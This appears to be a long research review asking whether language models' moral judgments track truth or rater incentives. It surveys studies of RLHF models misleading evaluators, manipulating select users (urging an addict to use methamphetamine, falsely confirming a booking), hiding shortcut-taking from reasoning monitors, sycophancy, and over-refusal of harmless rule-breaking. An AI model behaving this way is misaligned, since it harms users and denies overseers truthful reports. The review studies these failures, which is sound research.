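Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, less than a tenth of the average passage's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and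 it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

A model in that position can do little except guess and argue well for its guess. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained models stuck to one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer Llama model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. With the whole passage available, giving the right answer was an effective way to earn reward.

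The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original rise in reward and fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern didn't return, so the newer model or the new prompts must account for part of the difference. Accuracy near chance is also compatible with Wen and colleagues' main worry that approval would rise without any gain in correctness. Testing that would require human evaluators, and the reanalysis had none. It also didn't rerun the other two experiments, although about a third of the programming problems were cut short too.

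Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, and called the experiment a "model organism", a simplified system built to study a problem. A reader of the critique objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural, and that later papers had cited it as a natural example.

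Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that commercial systems trained on users' feedback have done so. But they think the experiment is poor evidence about how often this happens with paid raters. This seems right. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, so a model can learn to persuade when its reward can't depend on the facts. Whether ordinary training makes models more misleading depends on how often the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and neither side measured that.

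### Training on the approval of users and audiences

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The models reliably learned manipulative behaviour. In one scenario, a chatbot told users that a failed booking had gone through. In another, the chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

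Most users would rate harmful advice like this poorly, but the models learned to give it only to the users who would reward it, even when these were just 2% of the total. A model that can recognise these users from what they write can give them harmful advice without lowering its ratings from the other 98%, and a developer who reads a random sample of conversations will seldom see it happen. Further safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some scenarios but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

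The study is an early demonstration with small models and simulated people, so it can't show how often real users would reward such advice. But it shows that an average satisfaction score can hide serious harm to a few people. If the daughter in the feeding-tube case writes that she can't bear to be blamed, a model trained on users' approval might reassure her, but give a more balanced answer to someone who sounds calm.

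In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience rather than for ratings. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and El and Zou rewarded the versions that simulated audiences preferred. In the headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These effects appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% figure is a relative increase, so disinformation on social media may have started rare and remained fairly rare.

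Training could make a model less truthful by making it worse at working out what is true, or by making its statements depend less on what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with an index equal to one minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model assigns to a claim and whether it asserts the claim. The index is 0 when the model's statements follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. A model that always stated the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its statements would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index significantly, which suggests that the models' statements came to depend less on their beliefs.

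That result is close to the human simulator, which reports only what a person would believe. It is also evidence against the idea that a model's statements about values will track what it has learned about people's considered views, although the index measures mostly factual claims.

### A penalty that reduced only the talk about shortcuts

The same mechanism can operate without human evaluators. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

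Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) states that terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

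If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model saying less about each shortcut, or mentioning shortcuts less often when it didn't take them.

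Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Both runs were separate from the production models, and the first was small, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026).

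Similarly, if a developer penalised prejudiced remarks in a model's reasoning, the remarks might disappear while the prejudice continued to affect the model's advice. Such habits may also spread. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks and could be taught to other models. The shortcuts became more frequent as models became more capable, even while the models' real performance improved.

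### Evaluators' limits and evaluators' incentives

Most of these experiments support the claim that models exploit evaluators' limits. The incentive account depends on a different claim, that models learn evaluators' incentives. A limit is something an evaluator can't do even if she wants to, such as checking a long passage in three minutes. An incentive gives her a reason to choose the reply she thinks is worse.

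Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a financial reason to be right. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Before the model was trained, their error rate was 42.9%, which would have earned them about $2.36 per question. At 58.5%, the highest error rate in the study, they would have earned about $2.12, less than the $2.25 they would have averaged by tossing a coin. The trained model's arguments therefore cost them money, so a wish to please whoever paid them can't explain their mistakes.

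Incentives don't readily explain the training signals in that study either. One reward model was trained on feedback from people who had been told to do their best with no time limit, and the other on feedback from unpaid visitors to a website. The programming reward came from automatic tests. The simulated users and audiences in the other studies had no pay at stake.

Incentives can still make the limits worse. Nobody in the reading task gained by finishing early, but a rater paid per task does, and she may stop checking long before she has to. In the example at the start of this section, suppose hurrying raises the share of wrong answers she misses from 20% to 40%. Strong training then leaves a third of the answers correct instead of half. The pay scheme has made the model less accurate, which supports the weak incentive account. But nobody paid her to favour any particular mistake, and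 what the model learns depends on which mistakes are hard to notice in a hurry.

This difference affects what a developer should do. If raters miss mistakes because they lack time or expertise, giving them more of both, or tools for checking claims, should help. If they choose cautious replies because auditors punish direct ones, extra time won't help, because the raters may already know the direct reply is better.

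None of these experiments trained models on labels from raters working under different pay or audits, so none tested whether models learn the raters' incentives. *Moloch's Bargain* comes closest because its models learned to serve a commercial or political interest, but that interest belonged to the seller or the candidate. The simulated customers gained nothing by choosing a misleading pitch.

### Where checkable tasks can stand in for value questions

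Value questions often contain factual ones. The daughter's decision depends partly on whether her father would feel hunger if the feeding stopped, what the law allows and what he said about his wishes. A model that invents a medical statistic to support its advice makes the same kind of mistake as the reading model did, and a hurried rater is about as likely to miss it. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the factual part of the advice.

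These experiments can also stand in for value judgments when the target is what raters would conclude with more time and information. In the reading task, the answer key came from three to five evaluators who had answered each question without a time limit, and Wen and colleagues compared three-minute verdicts with that key. A researcher could do the same for the feeding-tube replies by asking raters for a quick choice and then a second one after they had read about the medicine and talked to families. If preference training increased approval in the quick choices but not in the considered ones, the model would have learned to exploit the raters' haste.

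The comparison is harder to interpret here than for reading, because careful people may still disagree about the feeding tube after a week of discussion. If they do, there is no single considered verdict to compare the quick verdicts with.

Chandna and colleagues' correction has no obvious equivalent for moral verdicts either. They could give the reward model the missing passage, which contained the answer. A developer can give a reward model the father's medical history and everything he said about his wishes, but the right verdict isn't written there. When two replies use the same facts and reach different conclusions, the reward model's scores still depend on what raters favoured in the past.

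Persuasion is also harder to judge when the question is about values. A model that convinces people of a wrong answer about a text has misled them. If a chatbot's argument changes the daughter's mind about her father, it may have misled her, or it may have raised a consideration she would be glad to have heard. Higher approval after training doesn't show which of these happened.

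## Evidence from deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The users who first tried it liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The episode resembles a natural experiment because the reward changed, the model's judgments changed with it, and OpenAI then restored the earlier version.

### The GPT-4o update

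According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

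Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In the feeding-tube case, it might have told the sister who wanted to stop the feeding that she was right, and then said the same to a brother who wanted to continue. Nothing relevant to such a decision changed that week, so a judgment that appeared with the update and disappeared with the rollback did not depend on what is right, or on what people value on reflection.

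Before the launch, the new version of the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

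Wages and audits can't directly explain what the votes added, because nobody paid or checked the voters. The episode does support a broader incentive account, in which the pleasure of hearing you are right is also a reward unconnected to merit. That account is reasonable, but it concerns what people in general enjoy, not how companies treat raters. In this case the paid evaluators did better than the unpaid ones. The testers who had doubts worked for OpenAI and knew its written standards well.

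The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures for a version trained without them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say what the primary reward signal consisted of. If that signal relied on paid ratings, those ratings had been restraining flattery, but if it came mainly from AI judges applying written principles, the episode provides little evidence about paid raters either way.

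In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, in effect accepting that a quick vote can misrepresent what the user wants.

### Where models and the public part ways

Most of a model's value judgments change little from week to week, so researchers have to assess them by comparing them with people's. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's phrasing, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged as resembling the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human verdicts each.

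They then asked ten models to judge each dilemma, once for every human verdict it had received, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. For the best individual models, which included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, this share differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small where at least 90% of people agreed. It grew to about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided, because a model often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

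The agreement on easy cases doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because all of them predict it. Russo and colleagues note that most people already know they shouldn't steal candy from a toddler. Raters, guideline writers and people who post on the internet all know this.

The divided cases look more promising for the incentive account, because audits that reward agreement with the majority could teach a model only the majority's verdict, but ordinary training can have the same effect when every rater is sincere. Suppose 60% of raters favour one verdict, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. With the weak penalty from earlier examples (β = 0.1) and no audits, a model that started with even odds would give that verdict 98% of the time, 38 percentage points more often than its raters.

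The study also compared the reasons people and models gave. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned and only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. An appeal to autonomy is a safe answer for a rater to favor if they fear criticism, since it leaves the decision to the user. A written principle about respecting users' choices could produce the same pattern, and so could the base model's training text.

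Some of this narrowness comes from the comparison itself. The human comments on each dilemma came from about 32 people, while a model's answers all came from one model. Even a thoughtful person would repeat herself if she answered 32 times. Models can also draw on more values than they usually do. When Russo and colleagues prompted them with values that people often raise on the topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3%.

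### Disagreement between models

If companies reward raters in similar ways, and those rewards explain what models learn, different companies' models should make similar judgments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found that older models often disagreed. They gave seven models 10,826 posts from the same forum and asked who was to blame. The models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Llama 2 7B. As far as they could tell, the posts were too recent to be in the models' training data.

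In one Reddit post, a woman refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious 18-year-old sister. The top comment blamed her, as did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 took her side. GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters.

Random variation doesn't explain such differences well, because each model was moderately to highly consistent when the researchers repeated the question. The disagreement counts against the idea that a single industry-wide set of incentives determined these verdicts. Incentives that vary by company could still explain it, for example if one employer punishes bluntness and another punishes evasion. But the companies also used different training text, guidelines and mixtures of feedback, most of which they haven't disclosed, so an outsider can't tell which difference mattered.

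Taken together, the seven models came close to the Reddit consensus. One would expect this if the models had some views in common and each also had its own leaning, because the separate leanings would partly cancel out. The common views could be widely held moral opinions, which the models might have learned from raters or from text, or they could be Reddit's in particular, since so much of the forum's older material is online.

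### Comparisons with lay people and philosophers

Most researchers have tested models' moral judgment by something like agreement with a crowd, which is a limited measure. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 75% scored models against a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' verdicts. Nearly all the papers used cases already reduced to their morally relevant facts. A model that had learned to predict approved answers could do well on many of these tests.

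In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) looked at reasoning as well as verdicts. Six models and a group of lay people had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and list anything else they would need to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them.

On 12 cases from published research, no model did worse than the lay people at any of these tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.33, so its answer would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay person's. The researchers then used 12 new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On the same task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers would win only 41% of comparisons with these cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also fell behind lay people, while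 GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were about level with them.

The people judging these answers were doing much the same job as raters. A model trained to write answers that raters like should therefore score well with these judges whether or not its reasoning is good, and the first result fits that explanation. The second result fits it less well, because the models presumably wrote just as fluently about the new cases. The models may have drawn on discussions of the published cases in their training data, or they may have been poor at separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Twelve cases are too few to be confident about either.

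Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than lay people. Perhaps they reason no better about everyday conflicts, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning. In the second case, the same limit would affect raters, however well companies paid them.

*MoReBench* (2025) uses 23,018 criteria for what a good analysis of its 1,000 scenarios should contain. Fifty-three experts with training in moral philosophy wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. The criteria don't reward a particular verdict. In a check on 30 cases, experts who argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same. The experts who wrote the criteria were paid, and a second expert reviewed each set, so they too had incentives. But the task required them to spell out what matters in a case and not just pick a reply.

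Models showed some partiality towards two moral theories, Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. The paper suggests this may be a side effect of common training methods. Rater incentives seem an unlikely cause, since there is no obvious reason why timing or auditing raters would lead them to favour Bentham and Kant over Aristotle. The amount written about each theory might explain the partiality.

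The best models met only about 60–70% of the weighted criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the test was unfair because the experts had written checklists while the models had written essays. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the scenarios and measured how much of the experts' content the models' checklists covered.

| Model | Experts' criteria covered by the model's checklist | Score for its open-ended answer |
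|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Some models may have been trained on the expert answers, since half of *MoReBench* is public. That can't explain the whole result, because the Mistral model dates from 2023, two years before the benchmark. Its high score may instead mean that the test is lenient. A response that lists many considerations is likely to include most of the experts' points, even if the model weighs them poorly.

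If the scores do measure knowledge, they are evidence against the strong incentive account. Models from five developers, with different raters and very different budgets, listed much the same considerations as philosophers did. The models are more likely to have learned these considerations from general text than from five different sets of audits.

Rater incentives could more plausibly explain the gap between the two columns. A model can apparently list considerations that it omits from an ordinary answer, and Zhu and Lazar note that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning strongly affect what it includes. A chatbot might be able to identify the father's earlier refusal as relevant but still leave it out because raters preferred gentler replies. But an essay has less room than a checklist, so any writer can be expected to omit some points. Incentives would be the better explanation if models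 mostly left out the points that raters had reason to avoid.

### Frontier models in 2026

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on several of these studies, now thinks the best models are much closer to moral competence than many people believe. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) reports a larger follow-up to the experiment with irrelevant details. Lazar's group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and added distractions such as an unrelated chat transcript. The models picked out much the same morally relevant features with or without the distractions.

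This comes closer to testing tracking than a comparison with majority opinion does, because a judgment that tracks a target shouldn't change when only irrelevant details do. But it still measures whether a model's answer is stable, not whether it is right. A model can also identify the facts consistently and still give inconsistent verdicts. Zhu and Lazar cite earlier work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

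In another study, the group asked models to help people get around rules. Some of the rules were reasonable, while others were absurd, unjust or imposed by someone with no authority, and breaking those would have harmed nobody. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok was equally undiscriminating, but it helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of rule, although they also refused too often.

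If raters everywhere choose refusals because reviewers won't fault them for it, that would explain why all the models refuse too much to some extent, but not why developers' models differ so widely. Lazar thinks the GPT models' behaviour probably comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, which would make it a result of written principles, even if audits helped to enforce them. Lazar is inferring this from outside OpenAI, and Google hasn't published the post-training methods behind Gemini's better results.

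Lazar's group also tested whether models' preferences were coherent. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven increasingly desirable versions of a statement, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the more desirable versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while GLM 4.5's base model scored 10%.

Training after the base stage therefore seems to do more than change the tone in which a model expresses existing values, though a base model may also do badly because it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Models were more coherent on subjects that the group judged close to their alignment training. This pattern doesn't particularly support the incentive account, because any training signal, whether from raters, AI judges or written principles, might make preferences more orderly on the subjects it covered.

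### The facsimile problem

Researchers disagree about what good scores on such tests mean. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models' moral reasoning is "way better" than the average person's. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues are more cautious. Their 2026 paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate). The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning well enough to give appropriate answers without being morally competent.

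For example, a chatbot advising a daughter about a feeding tube for her father may say that his past wishes should count. It may have worked out that they bear on this decision, or it may mention them because articles about feeding tubes usually do. The two processes give the same answer until someone asks about a case in which past wishes don't matter, perhaps because the father was talking about a different treatment.

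The incentive account describes one kind of facsimile of competence, in which the model has learned what raters approve of. In another kind, the model repeats ethicists' conclusions from its training text. This is less worrying as far as evidence goes, because if the ethicists were responding to the merits, their conclusions remain evidence when a model repeats them accurately. But such repetition becomes unreliable when the case is new. Good scores on familiar cases can't distinguish the two kinds from each other or from competence.

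Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026) that models have effectively memorised the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. He and his co-authors want questions that models haven't seen, with details that can be varied. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. They also want researchers to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list. This is a reason for caution about Russo and colleagues' results, which depend on a choice between two verdicts.

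*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, September 2026) tried to detect imitated arguments by questioning models about their answers. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument in every answer (an appeal to consequences, for example), including its own, and asked the critical questions that go with that type. A model that had only imitated the surface of an argument should have been unable to defend its individual steps.

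Most defences held up. GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1.0% of its scored defences and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 3.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 54.8%. The failures mostly came from hedging under pressure, and only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is wrong for this set of dilemmas. A weaker form could still be true, because a model that has read enough arguments may also be able to imitate replies to critical questions. The same models also failed coherence tests when they had to make moral decisions as agents. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the underlying worry as a lack of stable commitments behind the reasoning.

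One might expect a model to hedge under questioning if its raters rewarded caution. But hedging could equally come from guidelines that encourage epistemic humility, and it may be the honest response to an ambiguous dilemma. The scoring criteria don't distinguish justified concessions from evasive ones.

The study's most relevant result for rater incentives is that models sometimes justified a verdict to the reader with different types of argument from those they had used in their reasoning beforehand. This happened in at least 20% of dilemmas in the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could examine. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. The reasoning also held up slightly better than the justifications under questioning.

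Raters usually judge what the reader sees, so a model trained on their choices might learn to present reasons that differ from the ones it used. Henselmans and colleagues suggest instead that consequences are easier to defend in a few sentences. Some of the difference may also come from the method, since a single model classified all the arguments and, for Claude and Gemini, had only the developer's summaries of the reasoning. If the daughter asks such a chatbot why it advised against stopping the feeding, it may cite the effect on her family when its reasoning had depended on her father's wishes.

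## What evidence would show that learned values track more than incentives

To find out what a model's verdict depends on, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes too. Asking the model for its reasons won't settle this, because it can reach a verdict for one reason and defend it with another. Researchers could change the raters' contracts, choose questions where the rewarded answer differs from the one reached after careful thought, give two groups of raters opposed incentives, alter the facts of a case, or intervene inside the model.

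### Randomising raters' contracts

A company could recruit several hundred raters on identical terms, then randomly assign them to four pay contracts. One group gets hourly pay with no audits, another gets paid per comparison, a third loses pay when an auditor finds a chosen reply too blunt, and a fourth loses pay when the auditor finds it evasive. Everyone sees the same pairs of replies and the same guidelines. The company then trains several reward models on each group's labels, starting from the same base model, and uses them to score replies to new questions about values.

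Researchers would need to report both how much of the reward models' disagreement the raters' contract explains and how many rankings reverse when the contract changes. Suppose Reply B scores higher than Reply A by 1.2 on average when auditors punish bluntness and by 0.4 when there are no audits. Reward models trained under the same contract also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance between the two contracts is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the contract explains 64% of the disagreement. But B scores higher on average under both contracts, so the audits strengthened the preference without reversing it.

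If labels express raters' own values, the contract should explain almost none of the variation in them. If the strong incentive account is right, most rankings on contested questions should reverse when the audits reverse. An intermediate result would give the first estimate of the effect that the weak account proposes.

The pattern of scores could also distinguish carelessness, as Liu and colleagues model it, from pressure. Carelessness weakens every preference, while pressure shifts them all in the same direction. The table shows the reward gap in favour of a cautious reply for two questions, one where most careful raters prefer that reply and one where most don't.

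| Raters' behaviour | 80% of careful raters prefer the cautious reply | 20% of careful raters prefer the cautious reply |
|---|---|---|
| All judge carefully | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 30% choose at random | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| 30% choose the cautious reply to be safe | +1.82 | −0.24 |

Researchers should also predict beforehand which prompts the contracts will affect most. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do this for strain, predicting that models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on prompts about trauma and least on neutral ones. An audit for bluntness should likewise have the largest effect on the topics that auditors check.

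The golden-question experiment by Liu and colleagues didn't vary raters' pay. It also left out the contested questions where a contract seems most likely to matter, because a reward model was already more than 90% confident on all seven ordinary pairs.

A cheaper option for a company with good records is to look for sudden shifts in labels around operational changes, such as a new vendor policy or a revised rubric, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest. If the pay scheme changed on a known date, a shift on that date would suggest that pay influenced the labels. But the company may have changed the guidelines or the model in the same week, and either change could also have caused the shift.

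Even the full lottery can detect only incentives that differ between contracts. If raters in all four groups want to be rehired, that wish could shift every reward model by the same amount, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. To detect it, researchers could guarantee one group full payment in advance, whatever its members choose, and tell them there will be no further work. This would be better than adding unpaid volunteers, who would be a different kind of person from the paid raters.

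### Questions on which the rewarded and considered answers differ

On many questions the audits and good judgment favour the same reply, so a model that gives that reply provides no evidence either way. Researchers could use two groups of people to find questions where the two differ. One group studies the company's audit rules and predicts which of two replies would pass. The other group chooses the better reply, with plenty of time and information and with pay that doesn't depend on its answers. The researchers then give the trained model the questions on which the groups disagree.

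*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model's agreement with a factual claim as sycophantic only when the user is wrong and the model would otherwise have answered differently. If the correct answer is 6 and the user says 5, a model that would otherwise have said 6 but says 5 is deferring to the user. If the user says 6, a deferential model and an accurate one give the same answer.

The strong incentive account predicts that the model will follow the audit on nearly all the selected questions, while tracking predicts that it will follow the considered verdict. Suppose there are 60 questions and the model gives the considered verdict on 45. The strong account is then false for this set, but incentives may still explain the other 15. The base model should answer the same 60 questions before any preference training. If it also gives the considered verdict on 45, the raters' labels may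 have contributed nothing, and the model may have learned to give those answers from its pretraining text.

The result does not measure the overall influence of incentives. If the rewarded and considered answers differ on 6% of all value questions, then following the audit on a quarter of those distorts 1.5% of all verdicts. On the other 94%, incentives happen to favour the considered answer and could still cause many of the verdicts.

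A model's failure on these questions also doesn't show what caused it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, so the same fix may not work for both. Similarly, a model that chooses Reply B against the considered verdict may have learned this from audits, the guidelines, or cautious hospital leaflets. Only a comparison between contracts can separate the effect of the audits from the other two.

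### Agreement between models whose raters had opposed incentives

The two audited groups in the lottery have opposite reasons to misjudge, since one loses pay for blunt replies and the other for evasive ones. Researchers could train a language model on each group's labels and ask both models a new value question. The models should usually disagree if incentives alone determine the verdicts, but usually agree if the labels reflect values that both groups share.

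Suppose the models would agree with probability 0.8 if they track shared values and 0.2 if they have learned only incentives. Their agreement then favours tracking by 4 to 1. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 80% confident in tracking, and someone who gave tracking a 25% chance should raise that to 57%.

The same agreement is much weaker evidence against a third explanation, that both models learned the verdict from the same training text. If shared text would produce agreement with probability 0.7, the ratio is only 8 to 7, which would raise confidence in tracking from 50% to 53%.

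| Result | Tracking | Incentives alone | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The models disagree | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These probabilities are invented, but 0.7 is plausible. The lowest accuracy that Alizadeh and colleagues got on everyday moral claims without rater labels was about 81%. Two models with that accuracy would agree on about 69% of the claims if their errors were independent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during pretraining, models learn the distinctions people draw between kinds of moral concern.

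Asking more questions helps, but slowly. Even if tracking is correct, the models will disagree on one question in five, and each disagreement favours shared text by 3 to 2. On average, it would take about 54 independent questions to favour tracking over shared text by 4 to 1, but only about two to favour it over incentives alone by the same ratio. Several questions about end-of-life care wouldn't count as independent, so the real number would be higher.

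Making shared text a worse explanation for agreement would be more efficient. Researchers could first ask the base model each question and keep only the questions on which it had no settled answer, or favoured the answer that the trained models later rejected. If this cut the probability of agreement under the shared-text explanation to 0.4 and left it at 0.8 under tracking, each agreement would favour tracking by 2 to 1. However, the probability under tracking would probably fall too, because questions that leave a base model undecided tend to divide people.

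Researchers also need to compare the two groups' labels before comparing the models. If the labels hardly differ, the penalties may have been too small to worry the raters, and the models' agreement would show little about raters whose jobs are at risk. Both groups read the same guidelines, so the agreement could instead reflect the developer's values. Giving some raters in each group no guidelines would help rule this out.

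### Changing the facts of a case

Researchers can also test for tracking by rewriting a case and checking whether the verdict changes. In one version of the feeding-tube case, the father said years ago that he would refuse to live this way, and in another he said he wanted every possible treatment. That difference should affect the verdict, but changing his name or the order of the paragraphs should not.

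A model that had only learned to predict paid choices might pass this test, because raters also notice what the father said. The test needs changes that would matter to an auditor but not to whether stopping the feeding is wrong. For example, the daughter might mention that she is a journalist, which could make a company more nervous about a direct answer. The incentive account predicts a more cautious verdict, while the tracking account predicts no change. If changing the father's name changed 5% of verdicts and mentioning the daughter's job changed 30%, the 25-point difference would be a rough measure of how far the model had learned what worries auditors. Guidelines or training text could also have taught the model this caution, so researchers would need to check this result against the contracts too.

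Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and a procedure from another study would help. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a single respect and had five annotators rate 242 of them without knowing what each pair was for. They set the criteria for keeping a pair beforehand, including agreement by at least four of the five annotators, and 227 pairs met them. But a rule like this removes the hardest cases. People disagree partly about whether dementia weakens the force of an earlier refusal, so annotators may not agree that dementia is relevant.

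A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish competence from performance, citing language models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake reveals little about its ability to count. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. A model whose verdict changes with the order of the paragraphs may therefore still be able to weigh the right considerations. This is a fair defence of the model's abilities, but it doesn't help the daughter much, because the verdict she received depended on the order in which she told the story.

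### Looking for approval and rightness inside the model

A more ambitious test would build on the distinction between a human simulator and a direct translator. If a model represents "raters would approve of this" separately from "this is right", researchers could test which of the two its judgments depend on.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted. Researchers record the model's internal activations, a list of numbers h, and fit a linear probe:

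P(sycophantic) = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w is the direction in the activations that best predicts whether an answer is sycophantic, and b is a constant. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not be using it. The researchers therefore also steer the model by shifting its activations along w while it answers, and check whether its behaviour changes.

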